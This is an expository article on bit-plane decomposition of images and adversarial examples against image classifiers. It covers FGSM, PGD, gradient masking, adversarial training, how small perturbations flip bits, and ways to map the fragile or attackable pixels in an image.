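# Bit-plane analysis of images: locating attackable regions and training robust classifiers

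## Bit planes and adversarial examples

A greyscale digital image is a grid of whole numbers, one for each pixel. In the common 8-bit format, each number lies between 0 (black) and 255 (white), and a computer stores it as eight binary digits. Taking the same digit from every pixel gives a black-and-white map the size of the image, called a bit plane, so an 8-bit image has eight bit planes. Engineers use bit planes to compress images and to hide copyright marks in them. Machine learning researchers took them up because image classifiers fail on pictures that someone has deliberately altered very slightly, and bit planes seemed to offer a way to find the exploitable parts of an image and train classifiers that depend less on those parts.

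### Splitting an image into planes

Number the planes from 7, the most significant, down to 0, the least significant, and write bᵢ for a pixel's bit in plane i. The pixel's value x is then

x = Σ 2ⁱ · bᵢ, with i running from 0 to 7.

Division recovers any single bit: bᵢ = ⌊x / 2ⁱ⌋ mod 2. In words, divide by 2ⁱ, drop the fraction, and take 1 if the result is odd and 0 if it is even. Cao, Li and He (2026), in *LDP-Slicing*, use the same pair of formulas to take pixels apart, add privacy-protecting noise to the bits, and put the pixels back together. For a pixel of value 181, which is 10110101 in binary, the calculation runs like this:

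| Plane i | ⌊181 / 2ⁱ⌋ | Bit | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 128 | 128 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 128 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 32 | 160 |
| 4 | 11 | 1 | 16 | 176 |
| 3 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 176 |
| 2 | 45 | 1 | 4 | 180 |
| 1 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 180 |
| 0 | 181 | 1 | 1 | 181 |

The top four planes add up to 176, five less than the true value. The four lowest planes can add at most 15 in total, while plane 7 alone can add 128, more than the other seven combined (127).

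The difference is easy to see in a photograph. NPTEL's *Module 5.5*, a set of university course notes, explains that plane 7 is the picture thresholded at mid-grey, so pixels with values from 0 to 127 turn black and those from 128 to 255 turn white. Large shapes remain visible. The lower planes look busier, and the lowest resemble television static. A simple test for static is to compare each pixel of a plane with three of its neighbours and count how often it matches at least two. In pure noise, this happens about half the time.

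The boundary between high and low planes is a matter of choice. *Bit Plane*, a University of Catania lecture by Guarnera, places the visually significant content in planes 7 to 3 and says that noise and acquisition errors show most in the planes below. *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (Addepalli, B.S. and colleagues, 2020) sets the boundary higher. It adds up planes 4 to 0 of a sample photograph, finds only fine detail there, and treats planes 7, 6 and 5 as the part that matters for interpreting the picture. Methods built on bit planes therefore usually have a parameter that sets this boundary.

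A colour image has three channels, typically red, green and blue, with eight planes each, so 24 planes. Cao and colleagues convert the image to one brightness channel and two colour channels. This still gives 24 planes, but most of the structure is then in the top planes of the brightness channel.

### Small changes that fool a classifier

An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, although a person would still label it correctly. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier, had labelled correctly. GoogLeNet then labelled it a gibbon with high confidence. The pattern changed each pixel value by 0.007 on the network's internal scale, which corresponds to the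 smallest bit of an 8-bit image.

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear score, a weighted sum w·x of the pixel values, to explain how tiny changes to an image can have a large effect on a classifier. If an attacker shifts every pixel value by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, the score rises by ε·m·n, where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average size of a weight. No single change exceeds ε, but the total effect grows with n. Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so an attacker can make 3,072 small changes that all move the score in the same direction. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same method to work, and their attacks supported this.

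The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed to any single pixel value. An altered image x′ must therefore satisfy |x′ − x| ≤ ε at every position, which is a bound in the maximum norm (ℓ∞). Papers state ε either in grey levels or as a fraction of the full range, so 8 levels, 8/255 and roughly 0.031 are the same budget. Some researchers limit the total squared change instead, but the per-pixel limit is the natural one for bit planes because it applies to each binary number separately.

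To find a harmful change within the budget, an attacker usually works from the classifier's loss L, a number that is large when the classifier is wrong about the true label y. The gradient of L with respect to the image, ∇ₓL, gives for each pixel value the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one full step in that direction:

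x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

One step is crude, since the gradient may point elsewhere after a short distance. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard tool. Its update is

xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))),

where α is the step size and Proj clips every pixel value back into the range the budget permits. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget. For five test images each from two datasets, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that a network which withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone.

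Both methods assume a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model's structure and weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs.

### Measuring robustness

Four datasets recur in this literature.

- MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each.
- Fashion-MNIST swaps the digits for ten kinds of clothing and fashion items; *Fashion-MNIST* (2017) kept the image size and file format so that it could replace MNIST directly.
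- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes.
- ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, used mostly in a version with 1,000 classes, and is much the hardest of the four.

Goodfellow and colleagues remark that MNIST images are essentially binary, with each pixel meaning "ink" or "no ink", and they attacked them with perturbations of up to 0.25, or about 64 grey levels. A single high bit plane holds nearly everything in such an image, so good results on MNIST are weak evidence that a bit-plane method will work on photographs.

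Clean accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly without an attack. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under a stated attack with a stated budget. This measurement is an upper bound on the classifier's accuracy against all attacks within that budget, because a better attack may succeed on images where this one failed.

A better attack often did succeed. A common reason the earlier attack failed is gradient masking, in which a model appears robust only because its gradients don't lead the attack to adversarial examples that still exist. Bit planes are prone to this problem because the rounding in ⌊x / 2ⁱ⌋ makes each bit a step function of the pixel value. Its derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so PGD has no useful gradient to follow.

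Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at one leading conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. To attack a classifier containing a step with no usable derivative, they used Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the classifier unchanged to get its output but replaces that step with a smooth function, often the identity function, when computing the gradient. BPDA works well for rounding because the rounded image closely resembles the original.

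Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs. Something is wrong if a one-step attack beats an iterative one, if a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or if random guessing within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient methods miss. An attack with an unlimited budget should succeed on every image, and a larger budget should raise the success rate.

BPDA is one component of an adaptive attack, which is an attack designed with knowledge of the particular defence. By 2020 nearly all researchers who proposed a defence tried adaptive attacks on it themselves. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) nevertheless circumvented all thirteen published defences it examined, although most had already been tested with adaptive attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts over thirty peer-reviewed defences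 that later analysis has shown to be ineffective.

Comparing defences also requires a standard test that does not depend on how hard each evaluator tried to break the defence. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced one, called AutoAttack. Croce and Hein had found that PGD can fail because its step size is fixed and because the gradient of the usual loss vanishes when a classifier is extremely confident. In one CIFAR-10 model the gradient vanished at almost every pixel value, and dividing the model's output scores by a constant restored it. AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD that set their own step size, another white-box attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust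 accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

AutoAttack remains a standard test. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, reports results under FGSM, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, and AutoAttack. But Croce and Hein themselves say that AutoAttack is a minimum, and Tramèr and colleagues insist that no automatic procedure can replace an attack tuned to each defence. For bit-plane methods, a high score under PGD alone is therefore weak evidence of robustness, especially if the classifier rounds its inputs.

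### Adversarial training

One family of defences has held up. Adversarial training generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to label them correctly. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem: choose the weights θ that minimise the average, over the training images, of

max L(θ, x + δ, y), taken over all changes δ within the budget.

An attack such as PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training handles the outer minimum. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained against FGSM, cutting an MNIST network's error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Later work showed that training against a one-step attack gives little protection from multi-step attacks, since the network can learn to mask its gradients. Using PGD, Mądry and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues attacked the same method, measured 47%,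 and found no sign of gradient masking.

Adversarial training takes more computation, because each training step includes a whole attack, and it lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255, while the best undefended classifier reaches 99.5% on clean images. The 98 CIFAR-10 models at that budget average 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy. On ImageNet, where the benchmark halves the budget to 4/255, the averages are 73.12% and 46.69%. A perfect robust score may not be attainable on CIFAR-10. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites experiments in which robustness levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the attacked images fool people too.

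Researchers began applying bit planes to adversarial examples largely because they might provide comparable robustness without the computationally intensive inner loop, or with a smaller loss of clean accuracy.

### The founding hypothesis

People judge an image by its coarse structure and use fine detail only to refine the judgement. Adversarial changes are small, so they sit in the low planes, where people hardly notice them. A classifier that bases its decisions on the high planes should then resist them as people do. Addepalli and colleagues use this argument to motivate BPFC, a training method that penalizes differences between a network's outputs on an image and on a coarse copy of it. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2023) repeat the argument almost unchanged in *F²AT*. Goodfellow and colleagues made a related argument earlier, noting that an 8-bit image discards all information below 1/255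 of its range and that there is no good reason for a classifier to react to changes smaller than that.

The evidence for the claim about human vision is indirect. Addepalli and colleagues cite neural recordings in which information about an object's overall category appears about 51 milliseconds before information about its details. These recordings concern global shape versus detail, which is closer to blurring an image than to dropping its low bits. A high bit plane is coarse in brightness but sharp in space. Plane 7, for example, keeps every edge that crosses mid-grey at full resolution. The analogy with human vision is therefore suggestive but not enough to support the argument on its own.

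Qian and colleagues support the claim about where perturbations sit with a visual comparison. They split a clean image and its attacked version into bit planes and saw unusual textures in the attacked image's low planes, but no obvious difference in the high ones. They also acknowledge that the low planes hold real texture, which a network can use to improve its accuracy on clean images. Ignoring those planes would therefore discard useful information along with the attack.

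A perturbation budget of 8 levels equals the weight of plane 3, but such a perturbation can still change planes 4 to 7, so the hypothesis is partly wrong on this point. Adding a small number to a binary number can set off a chain of carries, just as adding 1 to 999 changes every digit. Guarnera's lecture gives the extreme case, in which a change of one grey level, from 127 (01111111) to 128 (10000000), flips all eight bits. Addepalli and colleagues acknowledge that low-magnitude noise can overflow into the most significant bits, depending on the pixel's value, and they add random noise before quantizing to reduce the effect.

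## How a small change to a pixel moves through its bits

A perturbation budget limits how much a pixel's value may change, but not how many of its bits may flip. Changing a pixel from 127 to 128 flips all eight bits, while changing it from 0 to 128, half the range, flips only one. Addepalli and colleagues warn that small changes can overflow into the high planes, and how often they do can be found by counting.

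Numbers below without a named source are calculated from the 256 possible pixel values, not measured on attacked images. Until the discussion of histograms, these calculations give all 256 values equal weight.

### Carries

Adding 1 to a pixel's value always flips its bit in plane 0. If that bit was 1, it becomes 0 and a 1 carries into plane 1, where the same rule applies. The addition ends at the first plane where the bit is 0, which becomes 1.

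In 127 (01111111), the lowest plane holding a 0 is plane 7, so adding 1 flips all eight bits. The pixel gains 128 from plane 7 and loses 64 + 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 127 from the planes below, for a net gain of 1. In the lecture notes *Gray Level Image Compression*, Wang (2021) also gives the step from 63 to 64, which flips seven bits, and points out that such steps disturb many planes even in smooth parts of a picture. Long carries are rare, though. Counting from 0 to 255 takes 255 steps and flips 502 bits, slightly under two per step, and only the step from 127 to 128 flips all eight.

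Now take a change of 8, the usual budget on CIFAR-10. In binary, 8 is 00001000, with a single 1 in plane 3. Adding it leaves planes 0, 1 and 2 alone and always flips plane 3. A carry goes further only if plane 3 already held a 1:

- 80 + 8 = 88 turns 01010000 into 01011000 and flips one bit.
- 88 + 8 = 96 turns 01011000 into 01100000 and flips three.
- 120 + 8 = 128 turns 01111000 into 10000000 and flips five.

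The exception is a pixel above 247, which clips at 255 instead of increasing by the full amount. A value of 250 (11111010) becomes 255 (11111111), so only its low bits change.

| Plane | Flips on adding 8 when | Values 0 to 247 (no clipping) | All 256 values, clipped at 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | planes 3 to 6 all hold 1 | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| 6 | planes 3 to 5 all hold 1 | 9.7% | 9.4% |
| 5 | planes 3 and 4 hold 1 | 22.6% | 21.9% |
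| 4 | plane 3 holds 1 | 48.4% | 46.9% |
| 3 | always, unless the value clips | 100% | 96.9% |
| 2, 1 and 0 | only if the value clips | 0% | 1.6% each |

Each plane flips roughly half as often as the one below it. The halving is only approximate because pixel values stop at 255. If they wrapped around to 0, the rates would be exactly 100%, 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6.25%, and plane 7 would flip at two crossings, from 127 to 128 and from 255 to 0. Without the second crossing, its rate is about 3%. Subtracting 8 from a pixel x gives the same table, because it flips the same bits as adding 8 to the inverted pixel 255 − x.

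A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If they were evenly spread from 0 to 255, adding 8 to all of them would flip the most significant bit in 96 of them, or about three per cent.

The table also shows that perturbations do not always fall in the low planes. FGSM changes a pixel by exactly the budget wherever the gradient is not zero, so a budget of 8 leaves the three lowest planes of an 8-bit image untouched, except in clipped pixels. By contrast, a change of 7 always flips plane 0, flips plane 1 half the time and plane 2 a quarter of the time, and flips plane 3 in seven cases out of eight.

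A general rule covers every size of change. As values count upward, the bits of plane i alternate in runs of 2ⁱ zeros and 2ⁱ ones. Let r be the remainder when the change d is divided by 2ⁱ⁺¹. Ignoring the ends of the range, the share of values whose bit flips in plane i is

min(r, 2ⁱ⁺¹ − r) / 2ⁱ.

PGD can change a pixel by any amount within the budget, not only by 8. If we assume, as a rough approximation, that every whole number from −8 to 8 is equally likely, planes 0 to 3 each flip about half the time, plane 4 about a quarter of the time, and plane 7 less than 2% of the time. Replacing a bit with a coin toss would also change it half the time, so this noise nearly erases each of the lowest four planes, taken one at a time. Small changes therefore do most of their damage in the low planes, as the founding hypothesis holds, but they also flip some bits in the higher planes.

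### What truncation does to a small change

In the full image, a flip in plane 7 does little harm by itself because the lower planes offset it. Truncation removes some of those planes. For example, adding 8 to a pixel with value 124 gives 132 when all eight planes are kept. With only planes 7, 6 and 5, the pixel goes from 96 to 128, a difference of 32.

Discarding the k lowest planes replaces x with

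T(x) = 2ᵏ · ⌊x / 2ᵏ⌋.

With k = 5, the setting that Addepalli and colleagues use for CIFAR-10, the bins are 32 wide. Write x as 32q + r, where q is the number of the bin and r, from 0 to 31, is the position inside it. Adding 8 has one of two results:

- If r is 23 or less, the pixel stays in its bin and truncation erases the change completely.
- If r is 24 or more, the pixel enters the next bin and its truncated value rises by 32.

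Eight of the 32 positions lead to a jump, so the average change after truncation is ¼ · 32 + ¾ · 0 = 8, the same as before. This holds for any change d no larger than the bin width w, because a fraction d/w of the pixels jump by w, which makes the average change d.

So truncation concentrates a perturbation in fewer pixels without shrinking it on average. By other measures the perturbation grows, with the largest single change going from 8 to 32 and the average squared change from 64 to 32²/4 = 256, which doubles the perturbation's Euclidean length.

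The ends of the range make a small difference because pixels in the top bin have no higher bin to jump to. Only 56 of the 256 values jump (21.9%), and the average change is 7. Many implementations stretch the remaining levels to cover the full range again. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) uses a rounding formula of this kind in its experiments. Stretching eight levels across 0 to 255 brings the average back up to 7.97.

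In the linear score of Goodfellow and colleagues, thousands of small weighted changes add up. If the pixels' positions within their bins are unrelated to the weights, truncating the attacked image leaves the expected total almost unchanged, because a quarter of the pixels each change by four times as much. A deep network may respond differently to a few large changes than to many small ones, so this result doesn't establish how a real classifier will behave. It does remove the simplest reason to expect truncation to help, which is that it filters out the perturbation.

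An attacker who knows where the bins lie can also do better than adding 8 to every pixel. Three quarters of those additions leave the pixel in the same bin, and some of these pixels would change bins if lowered instead. It is therefore more useful to count the pixels that can change bins in either direction.

### Fragile pixels

A pixel is fragile if it is close enough to a bin boundary for a change within the budget ε to alter its retained bits. A pixel with value x just below a boundary b can rise across it if x is at least b − ε. A pixel at or above b has to fall to b − 1, which it can do if x is at most b + ε − 1. So each boundary has 2ε fragile values around it. With ε = 8 and a boundary at 128, these are the 16 values from 120 to 135.

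Keeping one plane leaves only that boundary. *Exploring the role of Input and Output Layers* (2020) likewise notes that when an image is thresholded at 128, slight perturbations can affect only the pixels close to the threshold. Keeping three planes gives seven boundaries, at every multiple of 32 from 32 to 224, and 7 · 16 = 112 fragile values.

| Planes kept | Bin width | Boundaries | Values that jump on adding 8 | Fragile values (up to 8 either way) |
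|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 1 | 8 (3.1%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| 2 | 64 | 3 | 24 (9.4%) | 48 (18.8%) |
| 3 | 32 | 7 | 56 (21.9%) | 112 (43.8%) |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 120 (46.9%) | 240 (93.8%) |
| 5 | 8 | 31 | 248 (96.9%) | 256 (100%) |

The column for adding 8 repeats the clipped flip rates from the earlier table, since a truncated value moves up one level exactly when its lowest retained plane flips. The last column is more useful for choosing k. At a budget of 8, a bin must be wider than 16 for the values in its middle to be safe from changes in either direction. Dropping four planes makes the picture visibly coarser and still leaves 94% of values exposed. With three planes kept, halving the budget to 4 halves the number of exposed values, to 56.

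The closest published parallel involves a different kind of classifier, the weightless neural network, which turns its inputs into bits and looks up the resulting patterns in memory tables. In *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks*, Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues (2026) define the threshold exposure of an input as the number of encoding thresholds that lie within ε of its values. In their example, the thresholds are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, ε is 0.07, and the input has two values, 0.34 and 0.74. The first value can reach the threshold at 0.4 and the second can reach the one at 0.8, so the exposure is 2 and at most two bits of the code can change.

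An exposure of zero guarantees that no perturbation within the budget changes what the classifier receives, as does the absence of fragile pixels. Such images are rare among photographs, however. Even with a single plane kept, a CIFAR-10 image with evenly spread values would have 192 fragile values.

Coutinho and colleagues also varied the number of thresholds in the encoding on MNIST while holding the rest of each model fixed. They found that a coarser encoding could greatly reduce the success of attacks while only slightly lowering clean accuracy, though MNIST is unusually well suited to this approach.

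### Near-binary digits and photographs

The counts so far weight every pixel value equally. In a real image, the number of fragile pixels depends on the histogram, which records how many pixels have each value.

Images of handwritten digits have few pixels in the middle of the brightness range. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) reports that, on a scale from 0 to 1, about 82% of MNIST pixels lie near 0 and 8% near 1, with the rest spread fairly evenly between 0.1 and 0.9. If one plane is kept and the budget is 8 levels, the fragile band is about 0.06 wide and contains roughly 8% of those mid-range pixels, or 0.8% of all pixels. That is about six pixels in a 784-pixel image, compared with 49 if pixel values were spread evenly across the whole range.

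Even MNIST's much larger customary budget of 0.3 does limited damage. It widens the fragile band to between 0.2 and 0.8, which covers 59% of the possible values but only about 7.5% of the actual pixels. A pixel at exactly 0 or 1 must change by half the range to reach the threshold, which is why *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a toy thresholded model as robust to changes of up to about 0.5.

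Mishra and Adhikary (2014), in *An Easy yet Effective Method for Detecting Spatial Domain LSB Steganography*, note that grey levels in natural photographs generally vary continuously between a minimum and a maximum. Their example, the widely used test portrait Lena, has pixels at every value from 11 to 242. If pixels were spread evenly over that range, 48% would be fragile with three planes kept, and 7% with one.

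Pixel values in real photographs are not evenly spread either, and a small shift in brightness can drastically change the number of fragile pixels. If every pixel in a plain grey wall has a value of 112, in the middle of the bin from 96 to 127, none of them are fragile at a budget of 8. Brightening the photograph by 14 levels raises them to 126 and makes them all fragile, though a person would hardly notice the difference.

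One remedy is to put the boundaries where few pixels lie. This works for digits, which have a wide gap between ink and background. Chen and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 pixels form no well-separated clusters, so any set of boundaries lies close to many pixels. Placing more thresholds where the data are dense makes the problem worse. BTHOWeN, one of the weightless networks that Coutinho and colleagues study, does this to improve accuracy, but a small change near the mean can then cross several thresholds at once.

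### Gray code

Carries spread a small change across many planes, but the Gray code is a way of writing numbers that avoids them. *The Gray Code* (Doran, 2007) traces it to Frank Gray of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who wanted to convert voltages into digital pulses by steering an electron beam across a mask with holes for the bits. With ordinary binary, a beam near the border between 27 (011011) and 28 (011100) could pick up some bits from each and produce 24 or 31. Gray therefore arranged the codes so that neighbouring numbers differ in only one bit.

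The conversion from binary compares each bit with the one above it:

gᵢ = bᵢ ⊕ bᵢ₊₁, with b₈ = 0,

where ⊕ gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. A Gray bit thus marks a place where the binary number switches between 0 and 1. The value 127 becomes 01000000 and 128 becomes 11000000, so the step that flipped eight binary planes now flips one. Zhou, Panetta and colleagues (2013), in *(n, k, p)-Gray Code for Image Systems*, recommend Gray planes for reducing the effect of small grey-level changes and give the pair 98 and 99, whose codes are 01010011 and 01010010.

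An attacker with a budget of 8 can change a pixel's value by more than 1. Adding 8 without clipping always flips two Gray planes: plane 2 and the highest plane the carry would reach in ordinary binary. The rates for values from 0 to 247 compare as follows.

| Plane | Ordinary binary | Gray code |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 6 | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 12.9% |
| 4 | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| 3 | 100% | 51.6% |
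| 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 and 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Average bits flipped | 1.84 | 2 |

Gray code roughly halves the flips in planes 3 and 4 and reduces them less in higher planes. It changes nothing in plane 7, because g₇ and b₇ are the same bit. Zhou and colleagues generalize the code to other number bases and other spacings between the combined digits, and every code in their family also leaves the most significant digit unchanged.

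Gray code doesn't reduce the number of fragile pixels either. Each binary bit can be computed from the Gray bits from plane 7 down to its own position, so the top three Gray planes contain the same information as the top three binary planes. Both sets divide the 256 values into the same eight bins, with the same seven boundaries and the same 112 fragile values. The fragility comes from dividing a continuous range into bins, so relabelling the bins can't remove it.

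Although a small change in brightness flips few Gray bits, flipping even one Gray bit can change the brightness a lot. Doran points out that the Gray sequence is cyclic, meaning that its first and last codes differ only in the leading bit. In an 8-bit image these are the codes for black (00000000) and white (10000000). A flip in Gray plane 7 can therefore change the brightness by one level, from 127 to 128, or by 255, from black to white. *Embedding of binary image in the Gray planes* (2015), a paper on hiding marks in pictures, describes the same effect in terms of binary planes. Altering one Gray plane alters the corresponding binary plane and all those below it.

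### A fragility map

One can mark the fragile pixels on an image by checking how far each pixel's value is from the neighboring bins. With three retained planes, a pixel at position r within its bin must rise by 32 − r to enter the bin above or fall by r + 1 to enter the bin below. For a budget of 8, the pixel is fragile if either distance is 8 or less, except that pixels in the lowest bin cannot fall out of it and those in the highest cannot rise out of it.

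Here is an invented patch of 16 pixels, with a smooth grey background on the left and the edge of a darker object on the right. For each fragile pixel, the number in brackets is the smallest change that moves it into another bin. Pixels without a number in brackets are safe.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 125 (+3) | 127 (+1) | 110 | 48 |
| Row 2 | 126 (+2) | 129 (−2) | 104 | 51 |
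| Row 3 | 128 (−1) | 130 (−3) | 88 (+8) | 45 |
| Row 4 | 127 (+1) | 131 (−4) | 70 (−7) | 40 |

Ten of the 16 pixels are fragile. With a budget of 4, eight would be fragile, all in the background, and with a budget of 2, five would be. At the full budget, the attacker can choose between two levels for each fragile pixel independently, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different truncated versions of the patch.

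The background shows how truncation can help the attacker. Its eight pixels vary by only six levels, from 125 to 131, and a person would see plain grey. After truncation each pixel is either 96 or 128, and the attacker can choose which. By changing each pixel by at most four levels, the attacker can create a chequerboard with a contrast of 32 levels. Fragile pixels tend to occur together because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. Addepalli and colleagues use the same observation to explain why quantization error is correlated from pixel to pixel.

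The map marks where an attacker can change the truncated input, but it doesn't show whether the change affects the label, because it doesn't take the classifier into account. Suppose the patch shows a bird against the sky. If the classifier relies on the bird's outline, the chequerboard may have no effect on the label, while the two fragile pixels on the right could matter a great deal. The map would look the same for a classifier that relied on the sky.

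For the simplest of their weightless networks, where each memory table casts one vote for or against each class, Coutinho and colleagues showed when altered bits cannot change the prediction. If at most q tables can receive altered bits, the leading class can lose at most q votes and a rival can gain at most q. A lead of more than 2q votes therefore guarantees the prediction, however many thresholds the attacker crosses. A deep network has no such vote count, so finding which fragile pixels matter requires the network's gradients or an attack on the network itself.

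## Finding the regions of an image that an attack can exploit

A fragility map is computed from only an image and a perturbation budget, so it can't show which fragile pixels matter to a particular classifier. More informative maps require an attacked copy of the image, access to the network's internals, or thousands of trial predictions.

| Map | What it requires | What it marks |
|---|---|---|
| Fragility | The image and a budget | Pixels whose retained bits can change |
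| Plane-by-plane difference | The image and an attacked copy | Bits that the attack flipped |
| Bit-plane complexity | The image | Places where changes are hard to see |
| Regions of importance and attack | The image, an attacked copy and the network's internal activations | Pixels that support the label, and pixels that the attack changed most |
| One-pixel search | The image, its label and thousands of predictions | Pixels that can change the label on their own |

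The same test works for any of these maps: confine an attack to the marked region and see whether it still succeeds. *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (2025) gives the formula

x′ = x + N ⊙ M,

where N is the perturbation, M is a mask with 1 inside the region and 0 outside, and ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. FGSM and PGD then work as usual, except that they update N only inside the mask. A fair comparison gives every map the same area, since a larger mask always leaves the attacker more freedom.

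### Comparing the planes of a clean and an attacked image

The simplest map takes the exclusive-or of each bit before and after the attack:

Dᵢ = bᵢ(x) ⊕ bᵢ(x′).

The result is 1 where the attack flipped the bit in plane i and 0 elsewhere. Individual flips are hard to read by eye, so it helps to add them up over small blocks. With blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, each block has a count from 0 to 64 in each plane.

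These counts can mislead, because carries affect them as much as the attack does. Here are four invented pixels, each raised by 8:

| Before | After | Exclusive-or | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (01100100) | 108 (01101100) | 00001000 | 1 |
| 200 (11001000) | 208 (11010000) | 00011000 | 2 |
| 216 (11011000) | 224 (11100000) | 00111000 | 3 |
| 120 (01111000) | 128 (10000000) | 11111000 | 5 |

The attack changed all four pixels by 8, but a map of total flips would show the last pixel as five times as heavily attacked as the first. Weighting each flip by the value of its plane exaggerates the difference further, because the last pixel's flips, 11111000, would count as a change of 248.

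After an FGSM attack with a budget of 8, the map of plane 3 is almost solid and the maps of planes 0 to 2 are almost empty. The maps of planes 4 to 7 vary from block to block, mostly because some blocks have more values near a boundary. A fragility map gives much the same information without an attack.

If PGD's changes are independent and spread evenly over the budget, a block has about 32 flips in each low plane, with a standard deviation of 4. A count of 36 would then be no evidence that the attack concentrated on that block. The unusual textures that Qian and colleagues saw in the low planes of attacked images are therefore a sign of an attack, but a poor guide to where it was effective.

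Plane comparison is more useful when an attack changes only a few pixels, because the map shows which ones. It is also more useful when a classifier receives only planes 7, 6 and 5, because the differences in those planes then include every change to its input.

Even a perfect record of an attack's changes would overstate the attackable area. Zhao, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Pixel Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks for Images*, found that much of the perturbation from widely used attacks may contribute little to fooling the classifier. They estimate how vulnerable each pixel is and restrict an existing attack to the most vulnerable ones. They report that the attack remains as effective with fewer changes.

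### Local complexity in a bit plane

Steganography, the practice of hiding messages inside ordinary files, offers a way to map exploitable regions without a classifier or an attack. In *Principle and applications of BPCS-Steganography*, Kawaguchi and Eason hide data in the parts of a bit plane that already look like noise. Bit-Plane Complexity Segmentation (BPCS) measures the complexity α of a block as the number of changes between black and white along its rows and columns, divided by the largest number possible.

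An 8 by 8 block has seven neighbouring pairs in each of its eight rows and seven in each of its eight columns, so the largest possible number is 56 + 56 = 112. The invented block below contains a slanted edge and two stray pixels.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Changes along row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
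| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Row 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Row 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Changes down column | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | |

The rows contain 12 changes and the columns 6, so α = 18/112 ≈ 0.16. Each stray pixel accounts for four of these changes, and without the stray pixels α would be 10/112 ≈ 0.09. The value of α ranges from 0 for a uniform block to 1 for a chequerboard.

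Kawaguchi and Eason generated about four million random blocks and found an average complexity of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.047 (roughly five changes). They give 0.3 as a typical threshold, so a block with 34 or more changes counts as noise and the program may overwrite it with hidden data. For one photograph they lowered the threshold to 24 changes and hid data equal to about two fifths of the file's size, with almost no visible difference.

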